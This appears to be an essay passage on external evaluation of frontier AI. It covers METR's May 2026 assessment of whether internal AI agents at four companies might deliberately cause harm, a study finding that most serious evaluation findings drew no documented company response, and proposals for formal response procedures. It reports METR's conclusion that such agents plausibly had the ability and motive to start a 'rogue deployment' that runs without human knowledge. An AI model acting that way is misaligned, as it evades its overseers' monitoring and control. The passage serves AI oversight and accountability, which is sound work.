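METR's May 2026 report is a good test case for these questions because its terms are public. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm there.

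| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Version and users | Each company's most capable internal models at the time, used by its own staff |
| Access | The models and their unedited reasoning, plus non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI |
| Knowledge of questions and dates | The companies knew the dates and, if they hosted the models as usual, could have recorded the questions |
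| Time | An assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026, about 20 working days for four companies |
| Silent narrowing or stopping | Possible, since a company could leave without public notice until it had approved the disclosure of its information |
| Independent checks | METR's own tests and a survey, alongside the companies' answers about their monitoring |
| Recognition of the test | METR could look for it in the models' reasoning |
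| Money | No payment from AI companies, but free tokens |
| Redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where marked |
| Changes since | Companies have introduced several stronger models |

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work. The survey gave METR some evidence that didn't come from the companies' official answers, though people can misjudge how much they rely on such tools.

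METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which was that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. This was unwelcome news for all four companies. Their influence over the work would, if anything, have made the conclusion milder, so the weaknesses in the arrangement are not a strong reason to doubt it.

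The same weaknesses matter more for any reassurance in the report. If a company told METR that its monitoring covered a certain system, METR may have had little way to check this from outside. Readers should therefore give the warning more weight than the reassurance, and should not apply either to December 2026 models without newer evidence.

### Whether companies act on the findings

A sound evaluation can still have no effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that companies had responded to evaluations. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

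The researchers used developers' own safety frameworks to class 211 of the findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings recorded as having no response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly credited the finding. A developer that read a report and repaired the fault without mentioning it would count as not having responded. Even Anthropic's 24-hour repair of the monitoring fault that METR found would count only if Anthropic itself documented the repair and credited METR.

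The figure does show that the public usually can't tell whether a finding changed anything. This also affects evaluators, who can't decide whether to test for a fault again if they don't know whether the developer repaired it. Government action rarely makes up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

A comparison of AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs. An evaluator can ask for a simple version of these in its agreement with the developer. The developer would reply publicly to each serious finding within 30 days, saying what it had changed or why it had changed nothing, and would give the evaluator enough access to test the repair. For the virology test, the evaluator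 would need to keep some questions in reserve for the retest, because a developer that has seen the failed questions could repair the filter for those alone.
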